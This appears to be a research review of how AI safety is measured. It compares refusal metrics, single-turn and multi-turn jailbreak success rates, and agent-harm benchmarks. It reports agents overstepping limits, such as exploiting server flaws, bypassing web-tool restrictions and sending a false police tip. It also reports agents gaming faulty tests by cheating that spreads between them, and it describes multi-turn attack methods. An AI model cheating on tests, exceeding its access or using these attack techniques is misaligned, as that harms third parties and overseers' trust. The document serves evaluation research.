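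*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) introduces a test that measures the quality of a reply as well as whether the model refused. A refusal scores 0. For any other reply, a grader rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8. A vague reply rated 2 on both scales gets 0.25, and a detailed, convincing one rated 5 on both gets 1. Souly and colleagues found that earlier grading methods had exaggerated the success of many jailbreaks, which got past the refusal but produced poor answers. Their test can still give a high score to instructions that are convincing but wrong, because it may take an expert to notice the mistake.

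Another approach is to grade uplift, which the Combating Terrorism Center article defines as how far a reply moves someone towards an outcome they couldn't otherwise have reached as quickly or reliably, or at all. By this standard, repeating well-known facts matters little, even if the model should have declined. In a pilot described in the article, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models. That is about 92 per model, or three to four for each of the 26 kinds of misuse tested, so a model's results for any one kind can't be precise. Every test was a single question with no follow-up or jailbreak, which the article calls close to the easiest examination a model could face.

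### Training models to give safe answers

OpenAI has changed its training in a way that makes a refusal rate harder to interpret. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with refusal training using two prompts that asked for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering question but refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of bad intent. Its response depended on the user's apparent purpose, although the danger lay in the details of the answer.

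For GPT-5, OpenAI used a method it calls safe completion. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without usable details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The score multiplies helpfulness by safety, each rated from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer way of reaching the same goal. A full but clearly dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A reply that gets 0 on either factor gets 0 overall, however high the other is. With a weighted average, a high score on one factor can offset a zero on the other. If refusals carried 70% of the weight, a model that refused everything would still score 70 out of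 100.

OpenAI also rewrote its rules on wrongdoing, which now depend on whether a reply would make harm materially easier. A model may therefore describe in general terms how car thieves work but not give usable instructions. If the user states a clear intent to hurt someone, the model should refuse even the general description.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods by training two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning apparently legitimate but potentially harmful if answered in detail. It also graded each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

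In the controlled pair, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on malicious prompts about the same. Yuan and colleagues also report that the remaining failures were less severe and the models became substantially more helpful. The controlled pair is the better evidence that the training method caused the improvement. The helpfulness comparison is less reliable because it averages only safe replies. If one model answers more of the difficult prompts safely, its average includes prompts that the other's leaves out.

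A model can become safer while its refusal rate falls. Suppose an older model receives 100 dual-use requests, refuses 60, answers 20 safely and gives dangerous details in the other 20. A newer model refuses 20 of the same requests, answers 75 safely and gives dangerous details in 5. A test that counted every non-refusal as a failure would record 40 failures for the older model and 80 for the newer one, even though the newer one gave fewer dangerous answers.

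Conversely, a model can improve while its refusal rate stays the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without moving the boundary between refusing and answering. A refusal label can't capture that improvement. Anthropic's harmless response rate, which also counts safe redirections, avoids the first problem but not this one.

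### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score may also rise simply because models are getting better at everything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability in 26 chat models. The researchers combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language into one ability score, weighting the tests so that the combined score varied as much as possible between models. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated the rank correlation between ability and each safety benchmark, and treated anything below 40% as low.

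The correlation with ability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models. The ability tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena's correlations with the amount of computing used in training were almost the same as those with ability, at 79.8% and 61.5% respectively. Ren and colleagues warn that companies could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

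However, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people prefer, and a model can do well on both without refusing anything dangerous. In the same study, resistance to jailbreaks and most measures of social bias correlated much less with ability. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random scores would have one too. A safety gain can also be real when the correlation is high. If larger models give fewer dangerous answers, their users benefit whatever the cause, though the developer can't credit its safety research for the gain.

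Later results fit the idea that refusals depend largely on what developers choose to train. Grok-4 was generally more capable than Llama 4 Maverick but scored far lower on AIR-Bench, 0.40 against 0.71. When Scale AI trained Nemotron to resist dangerous requests, the model's accuracy on a graduate-level science test didn't drop. Ability still seems to help, since letting the original model reason before answering cut its risk score from 56.4 to 25.8. The trained model scored 38.1 without reasoning, which was worse than the original model with reasoning. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state whether the model reasoned before answering.

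*Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, recommends that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with ability. Artificial Analysis does something similar by plotting both its index and the refusal rate against its measure of intelligence. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers work, now publishes a risk ranking separate from its rankings of ability, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. But that ranking averages six tests, whereas Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a figure for each hazard.

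### Where a refusal rate is useful

Counting refusals is reasonable when a request has no legitimate use. Even under safe completion, a model refuses when it can't safely meet any part of a request, so the narrow scope of the Artificial Analysis index is also the best argument for it. Within that scope, a developer can run the same prompts before and after an update to see whether a safeguard has stopped working. A buyer can rule out models that do badly, provided the gaps between models are large. For a model that refuses 95% of 500 harmful prompts, the margin of error from the choice of prompts alone is about two percentage points either way.

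MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that another safety benchmark, AILuminate, has substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the grading model and variation between replies to the same prompt. AILuminate uses artificial single prompts, and a good grade means only that a system appears to present low risk, or lower risk than a set of reference models.

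A low refusal rate is more informative than a high one. It shows that an attacker can often get dangerous help just by asking, whereas a model that almost always refuses direct requests may still help if the attacker rewords the request or continues the conversation.

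## Fifteen models tested with single prompts and with persistent attackers

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured how often attackers succeed by continuing a conversation with 15 closed models, which the public can use but not download. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. Together the models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt each message to the model's replies. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if buyers believe models need extra protection.

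### Success rates in the two tests

These are the attack success rates for nine of the models:

| | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
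| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%. Four of them were Claude models, with single-prompt rates below 4%.

Models with similar results on single prompts could have very different results in multi-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differed by about half a point on single prompts and by 13.5 points over several turns. Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning had almost identical single-prompt rates, but their multi-turn rates were 80 points apart.

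Conley and Chang conclude that the two tests rank the models differently. For the nine models in the table, the two sets of rates have a rank correlation of 0.40. The nine include every model whose rates differed by more than 15 points, so the correlation across all 15 models is probably higher. Most of the disagreement comes from Amazon's models. The correlation for the other six is 0.89.

The models with the lowest multi-turn rates are too close together to rank with confidence. Eight had rates between 7.89% and 16.20%. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way if the attacks are independent. But those attacks came from only about 97 conversations, and the margin would be 6.3 points if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together.

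The researchers also scored the attacks by strategy and by type of harm. Average success rates for the five main strategies ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%, while the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart on every strategy. Conley and Chang take this as a reason to publish a score for each strategy. However, wide gaps between models don't show that the models' ranking changes from one strategy to another, and Grok without reasoning was highly vulnerable to all five.

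Attack success varied more by type of harm, from 3.70% of 54 attacks about bomb threats to 61.33% of 75 attacks about murder. Most models faced only five attacks of each type, so one more success raises a model's attack success rate for that type by 20 percentage points. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *MultiBreak* that, for some types of harm, models look safe in single-turn tests but are much more vulnerable over several turns.

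### One setting, 45 points

Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, a drop of 44.83 points. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model and the test stayed the same. The single-prompt rate fell by only 10.17 points, so someone who tested only with single prompts would have missed most of the benefit.

A safety score for one setting is therefore of little use in predicting safety in another, and a company that builds on someone else's product may not know which setting the product uses. Conley and Chang want developers to publish the safety effects of such settings. Reasoning doesn't help with every problem in conversation, though. Laban and colleagues found that it didn't help when harmless users gave a task in pieces.

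### What counts as one attack

The multi-turn rates are hard to interpret because conversations contain about 4.8 attacks on average. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which suggests an exchange of several messages. But they also say that success is marked on "attacker-response records", which could mean that each message and its reply count as an attack.

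The numbers fit either reading. A "conversation" could be a short exchange of five messages. It could also be a group of attempts at the same harmful goal, one for each strategy, since the study compares five strategies and most models faced five attacks per type of harm.

Either way, the published rate does not measure how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% per attack could mean successes in 11% to 54% of conversations, depending on how the successes are spread. That range is too wide to help someone decide whether to deploy the model.

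### Could extra tries explain the gap?

If an attack is an exchange of several messages, the multi-turn attacker has several chances to succeed and the single-prompt attacker has one. Suppose a multi-turn attack were nothing more than five separate prompts, each with the success rate from the single-prompt test. For Claude Opus 4.5, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9781^5, or 10.5%. The same calculation for the other models gives:

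| | Expected from five independent prompts | Measured in multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 74.6% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 87.5% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 99.4% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 99.5% | 30.9% |

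Five tries would explain nearly all of the increase for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, and most of the increase for Gemini. GPT-5.4 would need about ten tries. The published data therefore can't establish that conversation itself weakened these models' safeguards.

But the calculation probably exaggerates how much repetition helps an attacker, because it assumes that each try is independent. If a model behaves like the steady agent, so that some prompts always work and the others never do, repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker.

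In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a model's settings can change how much an attacker gains by retrying. They tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single reply hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual prompts varied much more widely.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Comparing one attempt with the best of several is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A fair test of whether conversation helps an attacker would give the single-prompt attacker the same requests and as many tries as the multi-turn attacker. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly argues that one multi-turn method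 may have a higher success rate than another simply because it makes more attempts.

Mistakes in grading could add to the gap. If a grader wrongly marked 2% of safe replies as harmful, a model that never failed would have a measured failure rate of 2% on single prompts. With five replies to grade, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6%. Conley and Chang used existing labels without rechecking them and don't report how accurate they are.

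### Why Amazon's models did better over several turns

Nova Lite's attack success rate fell from 63.61% with single prompts to 28.87% in the multi-turn test. An attacker with a whole conversation can open with any prompt from the single-prompt test and stop if it works. If both tests used the same requests and opening prompts, the success rate per conversation couldn't be lower than the single-prompt rate, apart from random variation. So either the tests used different requests or opening prompts, or the multi-turn figure is a rate per message.

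Conley and Chang don't say whether the requests were the same, and the two tests sort them into different categories. The single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. A model that swears freely but won't help plan a murder could do better on the multi-turn test just because the requests differ. The Cisco team also deliberately included single prompts with high success rates, so the multi-turn attackers may have opened with weaker ones.

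Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn rate therefore shouldn't reassure a buyer, because about a third of the single-prompt attacks on it succeeded. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Their rule would rightly flag this model, but it would miss one that failed 90% of the time on both tests.

### Bare models and finished products

The Cisco study tested models without the standing instructions, content filters and other safeguards that companies add to products. These safeguards can matter a lot, as Anthropic's standing instructions did for Claude Fable 5.1. Conley and Chang's figures are most useful to companies planning to build their own products on these models, and may overstate the risk from a finished chatbot.

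The gap between the two tests could also widen or narrow. A filter that checks each message separately may stop a blunt request but miss one spread across several turns, while a filter that reads the whole conversation may catch both.

Product safeguards don't stop every persistent user. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that covert testers used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) identifies the platforms as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says investigators got past the safeguards on all four. These results show that safeguards can fail, but four platforms are too few to estimate how often.

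### The same requests at different lengths

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, avoided one weakness of the Cisco comparison by starting every conversation from the same set of harmful requests. They collected 2,000 requests, each with an image, and turned each one into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. They then tested 17 models that handle both images and text. These are the attack success rates, with each conversation counted as one attempt:

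| | Average of 17 models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 19.0% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| 2 turns | 33.2% | 35.8% | 19.1% |
| 4 turns | 43.7% | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| 6 turns | 44.7% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| 8 turns | 49.1% | 50.8% | 42.2% |

All 17 models did worse over eight turns than on a single prompt, and about four fifths of the average increase in failures had happened by the fourth turn. The conversations were scripted in advance, so the attacker couldn't respond to a refusal by trying something else, which makes extra tries an unlikely explanation for the increase.

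Still, the longer conversations differed from the single prompts in more than length. Zhu and colleagues wrote them using four known jailbreak techniques, which also disguised the requests. They edited out refusals, so the conversation history showed the tested model an unusually cooperative assistant. Three models had already blocked some of the requests when asked directly, and two of those models were among the 17, so the single-prompt rates may be too low.

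An "unsafe" reply in this study can also be fairly mild. On health, financial and legal questions, a reply counted as unsafe if it didn't state that it wasn't professional advice. Attacks seeking financial advice succeeded more than 65% of the time against every model, which may reflect missing disclaimers more than dangerous help. The models tested are now old.

The single-prompt rates partly predicted the rates in longer conversations. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between single-prompt and eight-turn rates was 0.67. Llama 3.2 90B had the lowest rate on single prompts and at every conversation length. But GPT-4o fell from fifth safest to eleventh, and the smallest Gemma model fell from tenth to last.

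### A correlation that depends on the weakest models

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a slightly higher correlation. The benchmark tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single-turn items and 100 four-turn conversations. The situations include secret spending on livestreams and offline meetings with strangers. A language model graded each reply or whole conversation from −2, for clearly helping with something dangerous, to +2, for a safe and useful answer.

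The models' average scores on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.73. InternLM2.5-20B ranked first on single messages and third in conversation. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

The correlation depends heavily on the weakest models. The same four models came last on both tests, and the correlation among the other nine is only about 0.20. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but single-turn scores seem to have been more useful for identifying bad models than for choosing among the better ones.

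Here too, some models did better in conversations than on single prompts, and others did worse. GLM-4-32B gave risky answers to 35.5% of the single-turn items but in 13.0% of the conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate rose from 22.1% to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues used different items for the two tests and warn that the difference in average scores isn't the effect of adding turns. They also used fixed user messages, which give every model the same test but may not fit what the model has just said.

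Both leading models had serious weaknesses that their averages didn't show. InternLM2.5-20B gave risky answers to 12 of 15 items about offline meetings. GLM-4-32B did so in six of ten conversations where the user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. The automatic grader may have been too strict, since it gave the lower score in 38 of its 40 disagreements with a human grader.

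### When the first message is enough

An attack can succeed for reasons other than persistence. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a language model trained to attack had up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It pursued five harmful goals with each model, for a total of 15 conversations. Three language models graded every reply from 1 to 5, and a reply counted as a breach only if at least two of them gave it a 4 or 5.

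The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. A test that stopped after one message would have found three of the four breaches. In the other conversations, models tended to refuse more firmly in later rounds. This may partly be a selection effect, because conversations ended when the attacker succeeded and later rounds therefore include only models that had already resisted.

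The attacker was also poorly suited to long conversations, since Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-turn examples. In earlier trials lasting more than about 15 turns, it drifted from its goal and began thanking the target model for its insights. In the main experiment, it lost three turns, all against Gemini, because it refused to attack. A better attacker might have found more breaches in later rounds.

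The study ran only one conversation for each combination of model and goal, which is too few to compare the models. Even the overall rate of 27% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%. The study is useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that safeguards always weaken under pressure.

### The case for single-turn tests

Single-turn tests are much cheaper than multi-turn ones. Owiredu-Ashley planned 6,000 conversations but ran only 15 because of the cost, and even those needed about 336 judgments from the grading models. A single-turn test needs one reply and one judgment per prompt. Conley and Chang used 2,006 prompts per model, which gives their single-prompt rates margins of error of about two points or less.

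Single-prompt tests are also easier to repeat. Every model gets the same prompts, so scores don't differ because an attacker lost track of its goal in one conversation. An adaptive attacker sends different messages in each run, and a better attacker can make an unchanged model look less safe.

A single-turn test is also a useful minimum requirement, because any attacker can begin with one prompt. Nova Micro's single-turn result of 64.91% is enough to rule it out for a public service that has no further safeguards. Evaluators can then run the more expensive multi-turn tests only on models that pass.

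A low single-prompt attack success rate can't replace multi-turn testing. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both stay within a 3% limit on single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. The multi-turn tests cover only attackers who adapt within a conversation, and an attacker who learns across sessions could do better against either model.

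## Safety scores from chat and the behaviour of agents with tools

A chat model can do harm only through what it writes, so a safety test can look for dangerous text. An agent can also delete files, send money or publish private documents, and may do so without writing anything objectionable. Whether it avoids harm therefore depends on how it uses its tools over a whole task, as well as on whether it refuses harmful requests, and it can cause harm even when nobody asked for anything harmful.

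Refusal rates poorly capture several ways an agent with tools can cause harm. Some harm comes from steps that are acceptable separately. Copying a staff list into a folder is fine, and so is making a folder public, but doing both with the same folder exposes the list. Harm can also depend on the state of the computer, since deleting old files is routine if there is a backup but can permanently destroy needed data if there isn't. An agent may also cause harm by doing an ordinary job carelessly.

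### One harmful task over several turns

In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same harmful tasks in a single request and over several. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 tasks, mostly taken from earlier benchmarks. The tasks involve a browser, a file system, a command line, a database or the note-taking program Notion. A language model rewrote each task as a series of requests with the same harmful result, and the researchers reviewed every series by hand. About 70% of the rewrites kept the harmful task whole but hid it behind an extra step. The others split the task into parts that looked harmless separately. The average series had 3.2 turns.

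Each series counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. Attack success rose by an average of 16 points across six models. These are the results for four of them, with Gemini's single-request rate worked out from the average:

| | Single request | Several turns | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 51% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 72% | 27 |
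| Gemini 3 Flash | about 65% | 79% | about 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 89% | 9 |

The rate rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Coder and 10 for Seed-1.6. DeepSeek's small rise isn't evidence of safety, because a model that already completes 80% of harmful tasks can't get much worse. The single-request test ranked these four models correctly but predicted the gaps between them poorly. Claude's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 35 points to 17, and GPT-5.2's lead over Claude grew from 8 points to 21.

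Extra tries might explain much of the gap in the Cisco study, but they can't explain this one, because the agent received each series only once. Length seems to matter too. In a test of Claude on 70 tasks, adding unrelated chores between the turns raised the success rate further, although the chores did nothing to disguise the request. Dividing the tasks into more turns had a larger effect, raising the success rate from 14.3% for single requests to 58.6% over ten turns.

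The size of the rise depends heavily on the tasks. On a sample of 100, Claude's rate doubled from 44% to 88%, a much larger increase than on the full benchmark. The paper describes the sample as random, but a random sample would very rarely differ this much from the full benchmark. Four human experts also split 100 tasks themselves, and their versions succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 39% for the single requests.

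ToolShield, a defence proposed in the same paper, has the agent practise before deployment. When the agent gets a new tool, it reads the documentation, invents harmful uses, tries them in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) and writes down what it learned. Those lessons then become part of its instructions. On the full benchmark, ToolShield cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by an average of 30 points. For Claude, that rate fell from 72% to 22%, while the single-request rate fell to 9.6%, still about 12 points lower than the multi-turn rate.

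Claude refused none of 170 ordinary tasks, with or without the lessons. Only ten other tasks involved harmless requests that the lessons might wrongly forbid, so there is little evidence on over-refusal. The attackers didn't know about the lessons, and might have found ways around them if they had.

### Attackers who follow up

MT-AgentRisk uses fixed sequences of requests. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Tarun, Mandal and colleagues built STING, an automated attacker that adapts to the agent's replies. One model generates a harmless-looking persona and a plan in phases, another sends follow-up requests to carry out each phase, and others classify whether the agent refused, partly complied or completed the task.

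STING got agents to complete more of the illicit tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark than single prompts did. It also outperformed multi-turn attacks that were designed for chatbots and adapted to agents. An agent that resists those attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks designed for agents.

Tarun and colleagues measure both whether an agent fails and how soon. Suppose two agents under attack each fail on 60% of tasks within ten turns, one always on the first turn and the other always on the tenth. Their final scores are the same, but an attacker needs much less persistence to make the first agent fail. They plot the share of tasks on which the agent has failed by each turn and measure the area under the curve, which is ten times larger for the first agent.

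The same approach can estimate how much a language multiplies the risk at each turn. In tests in six languages other than English, languages with less training text were not consistently riskier, so a developer can't assume that the supported language with the least training text is the riskiest.

### Attempted harm and actual damage

The users in these attacks all want something harmful, but *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) also includes users who don't. In its 356 tasks, agents work with real software in a sandbox, including local copies of web services, and language models play colleagues and customers. In some tasks the user has bad intentions, and in others a colleague or customer does. In the rest nobody means any harm, but the easiest way to do the job is unsafe.

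The researchers scored each run in two ways. A script checked the final state of the system for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 also read the agent's reasoning and actions and counted unsafe attempts even if they failed. Both unsafe rates in this table cover only runs in which the agent got far enough to face the risk:

| | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Damage found by the script | Runs that failed before the risk |
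|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

The paper's headline range of 49% to 73% comes from the first column. Many of the other runs ended early because the agent couldn't log in or navigate a website. As a share of all tasks, the rate is about 30% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 41% for o3-mini.

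The choice of scoring method changes which model looks safest. o3-mini ranks last when GPT-4.1 does the scoring but first when the script does, while GPT-5 has the highest rate of actual damage. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also completed the most tasks correctly, so the weaker models probably attempted more harm but carried out less of it. The script also misses some harms, such as abusive messages, so its scores can't show which model is safer.

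Some unsafe results come more from incompetence than from willingness, but incompetence can also make an agent look safe. In MT-AgentRisk, 302 multi-turn runs ended with neither a refusal nor a completed task, and 74% of those ended in technical errors. A more skilled agent that was equally willing to carry out harmful requests would complete some of those tasks and get a worse safety score.

A refusal test can reveal little about how carelessly a model works. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user, but in 85.7% of tasks where nobody meant harm. The researchers chose the harmless tasks for their hidden dangers, so the second figure doesn't represent everyday use. Still, a developer who tested only malicious requests would have thought this was one of the safer models. Claude Sonnet 4 was much safer on the harmless tasks but less safe with malicious users.

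The failures were often mundane. GPT-4o put a secret access key directly into a program's code. Several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. That request was dangerous because of who made it, so an agent has to check who is asking before it acts.

### Harm that a model grader misses

Both MT-AgentRisk and OpenAgentSafety use GPT-4.1 as a grader. In MT-AgentRisk, people checked a sample of runs that the grader had marked as completed harm and confirmed about 94% of them (95% for single requests and 92% for several turns). If those rates applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, correcting for them would reduce its 27-point rise to about 24 points, so false alarms don't explain the main result.

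But that check left out the runs that GPT-4.1 had marked as refused or failed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had two experts label 100 of GPT-4o's runs, regardless of how GPT-4.1 had marked them. The experts labelled 72% unsafe, compared with only 36% for GPT-4.1, which often missed cases where the agent carried out the unsafe request without agreeing to it in words. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for GPT-4o.

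### Failures on real websites

Agents have also overstepped on real systems with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

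In one case, Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test, and nobody noticed for two months. Anthropic responded to the incidents by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This prevents more such accidents in tests, but also makes the tests less like the work customers give agents.

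Two related investigations give very different estimates of how often agents overstep. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%).

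Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by contrast, reports four cases of unauthorised access to real systems in a search of about 481 million transcripts, or fewer than one in 100 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Among the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out for closer review, the rate is about one in 2.3 million. Neither investigation measured ordinary use. The count also depends on the search, since an earlier one missed the transcripts containing the fourth case.

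These incidents weaken the objection that agents misbehave only because researchers give them simulated tools. However, in the four cases from the larger search, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so its actions are poor evidence that it would knowingly break into a real system. They do show that a sandbox is safe only if it is actually isolated, whatever the agent believes.

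### Agents that copy a cheat

An agent tested alone may behave differently when it can see what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent runs. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of runs when working alone.

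In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

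Scores from agents working alone could not have predicted how GPT-4.1 and Terra would compare after seeing a cheat. Before they saw one, GPT-4.1 looked slightly better, but the gap was only 8 points and could be due to chance. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 was clearly worse, by 28 points.

Teammates account for only part of the increase. Luna cheated in 44% of runs even when the record contained no cheat, compared with 7% in the first experiment. The likely cause is a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and worked without the sentence.

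An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Seeing a cheat in the record may lead agents to cheat partly by suggesting that it's allowed and partly by showing them code that passes the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before anyone had accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it said that it had.

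Cheating didn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 Luna agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds on one problem, but all 3,055 agent runs on the next problem followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in other kinds of work.

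### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also become less safe in a team without copying anyone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and spending less. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

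The share of cases that the teams' programs caught fell by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview lost the least (3 points) and the other models lost 12 to 17. A model's loss on one task therefore did not predict its loss on the other.

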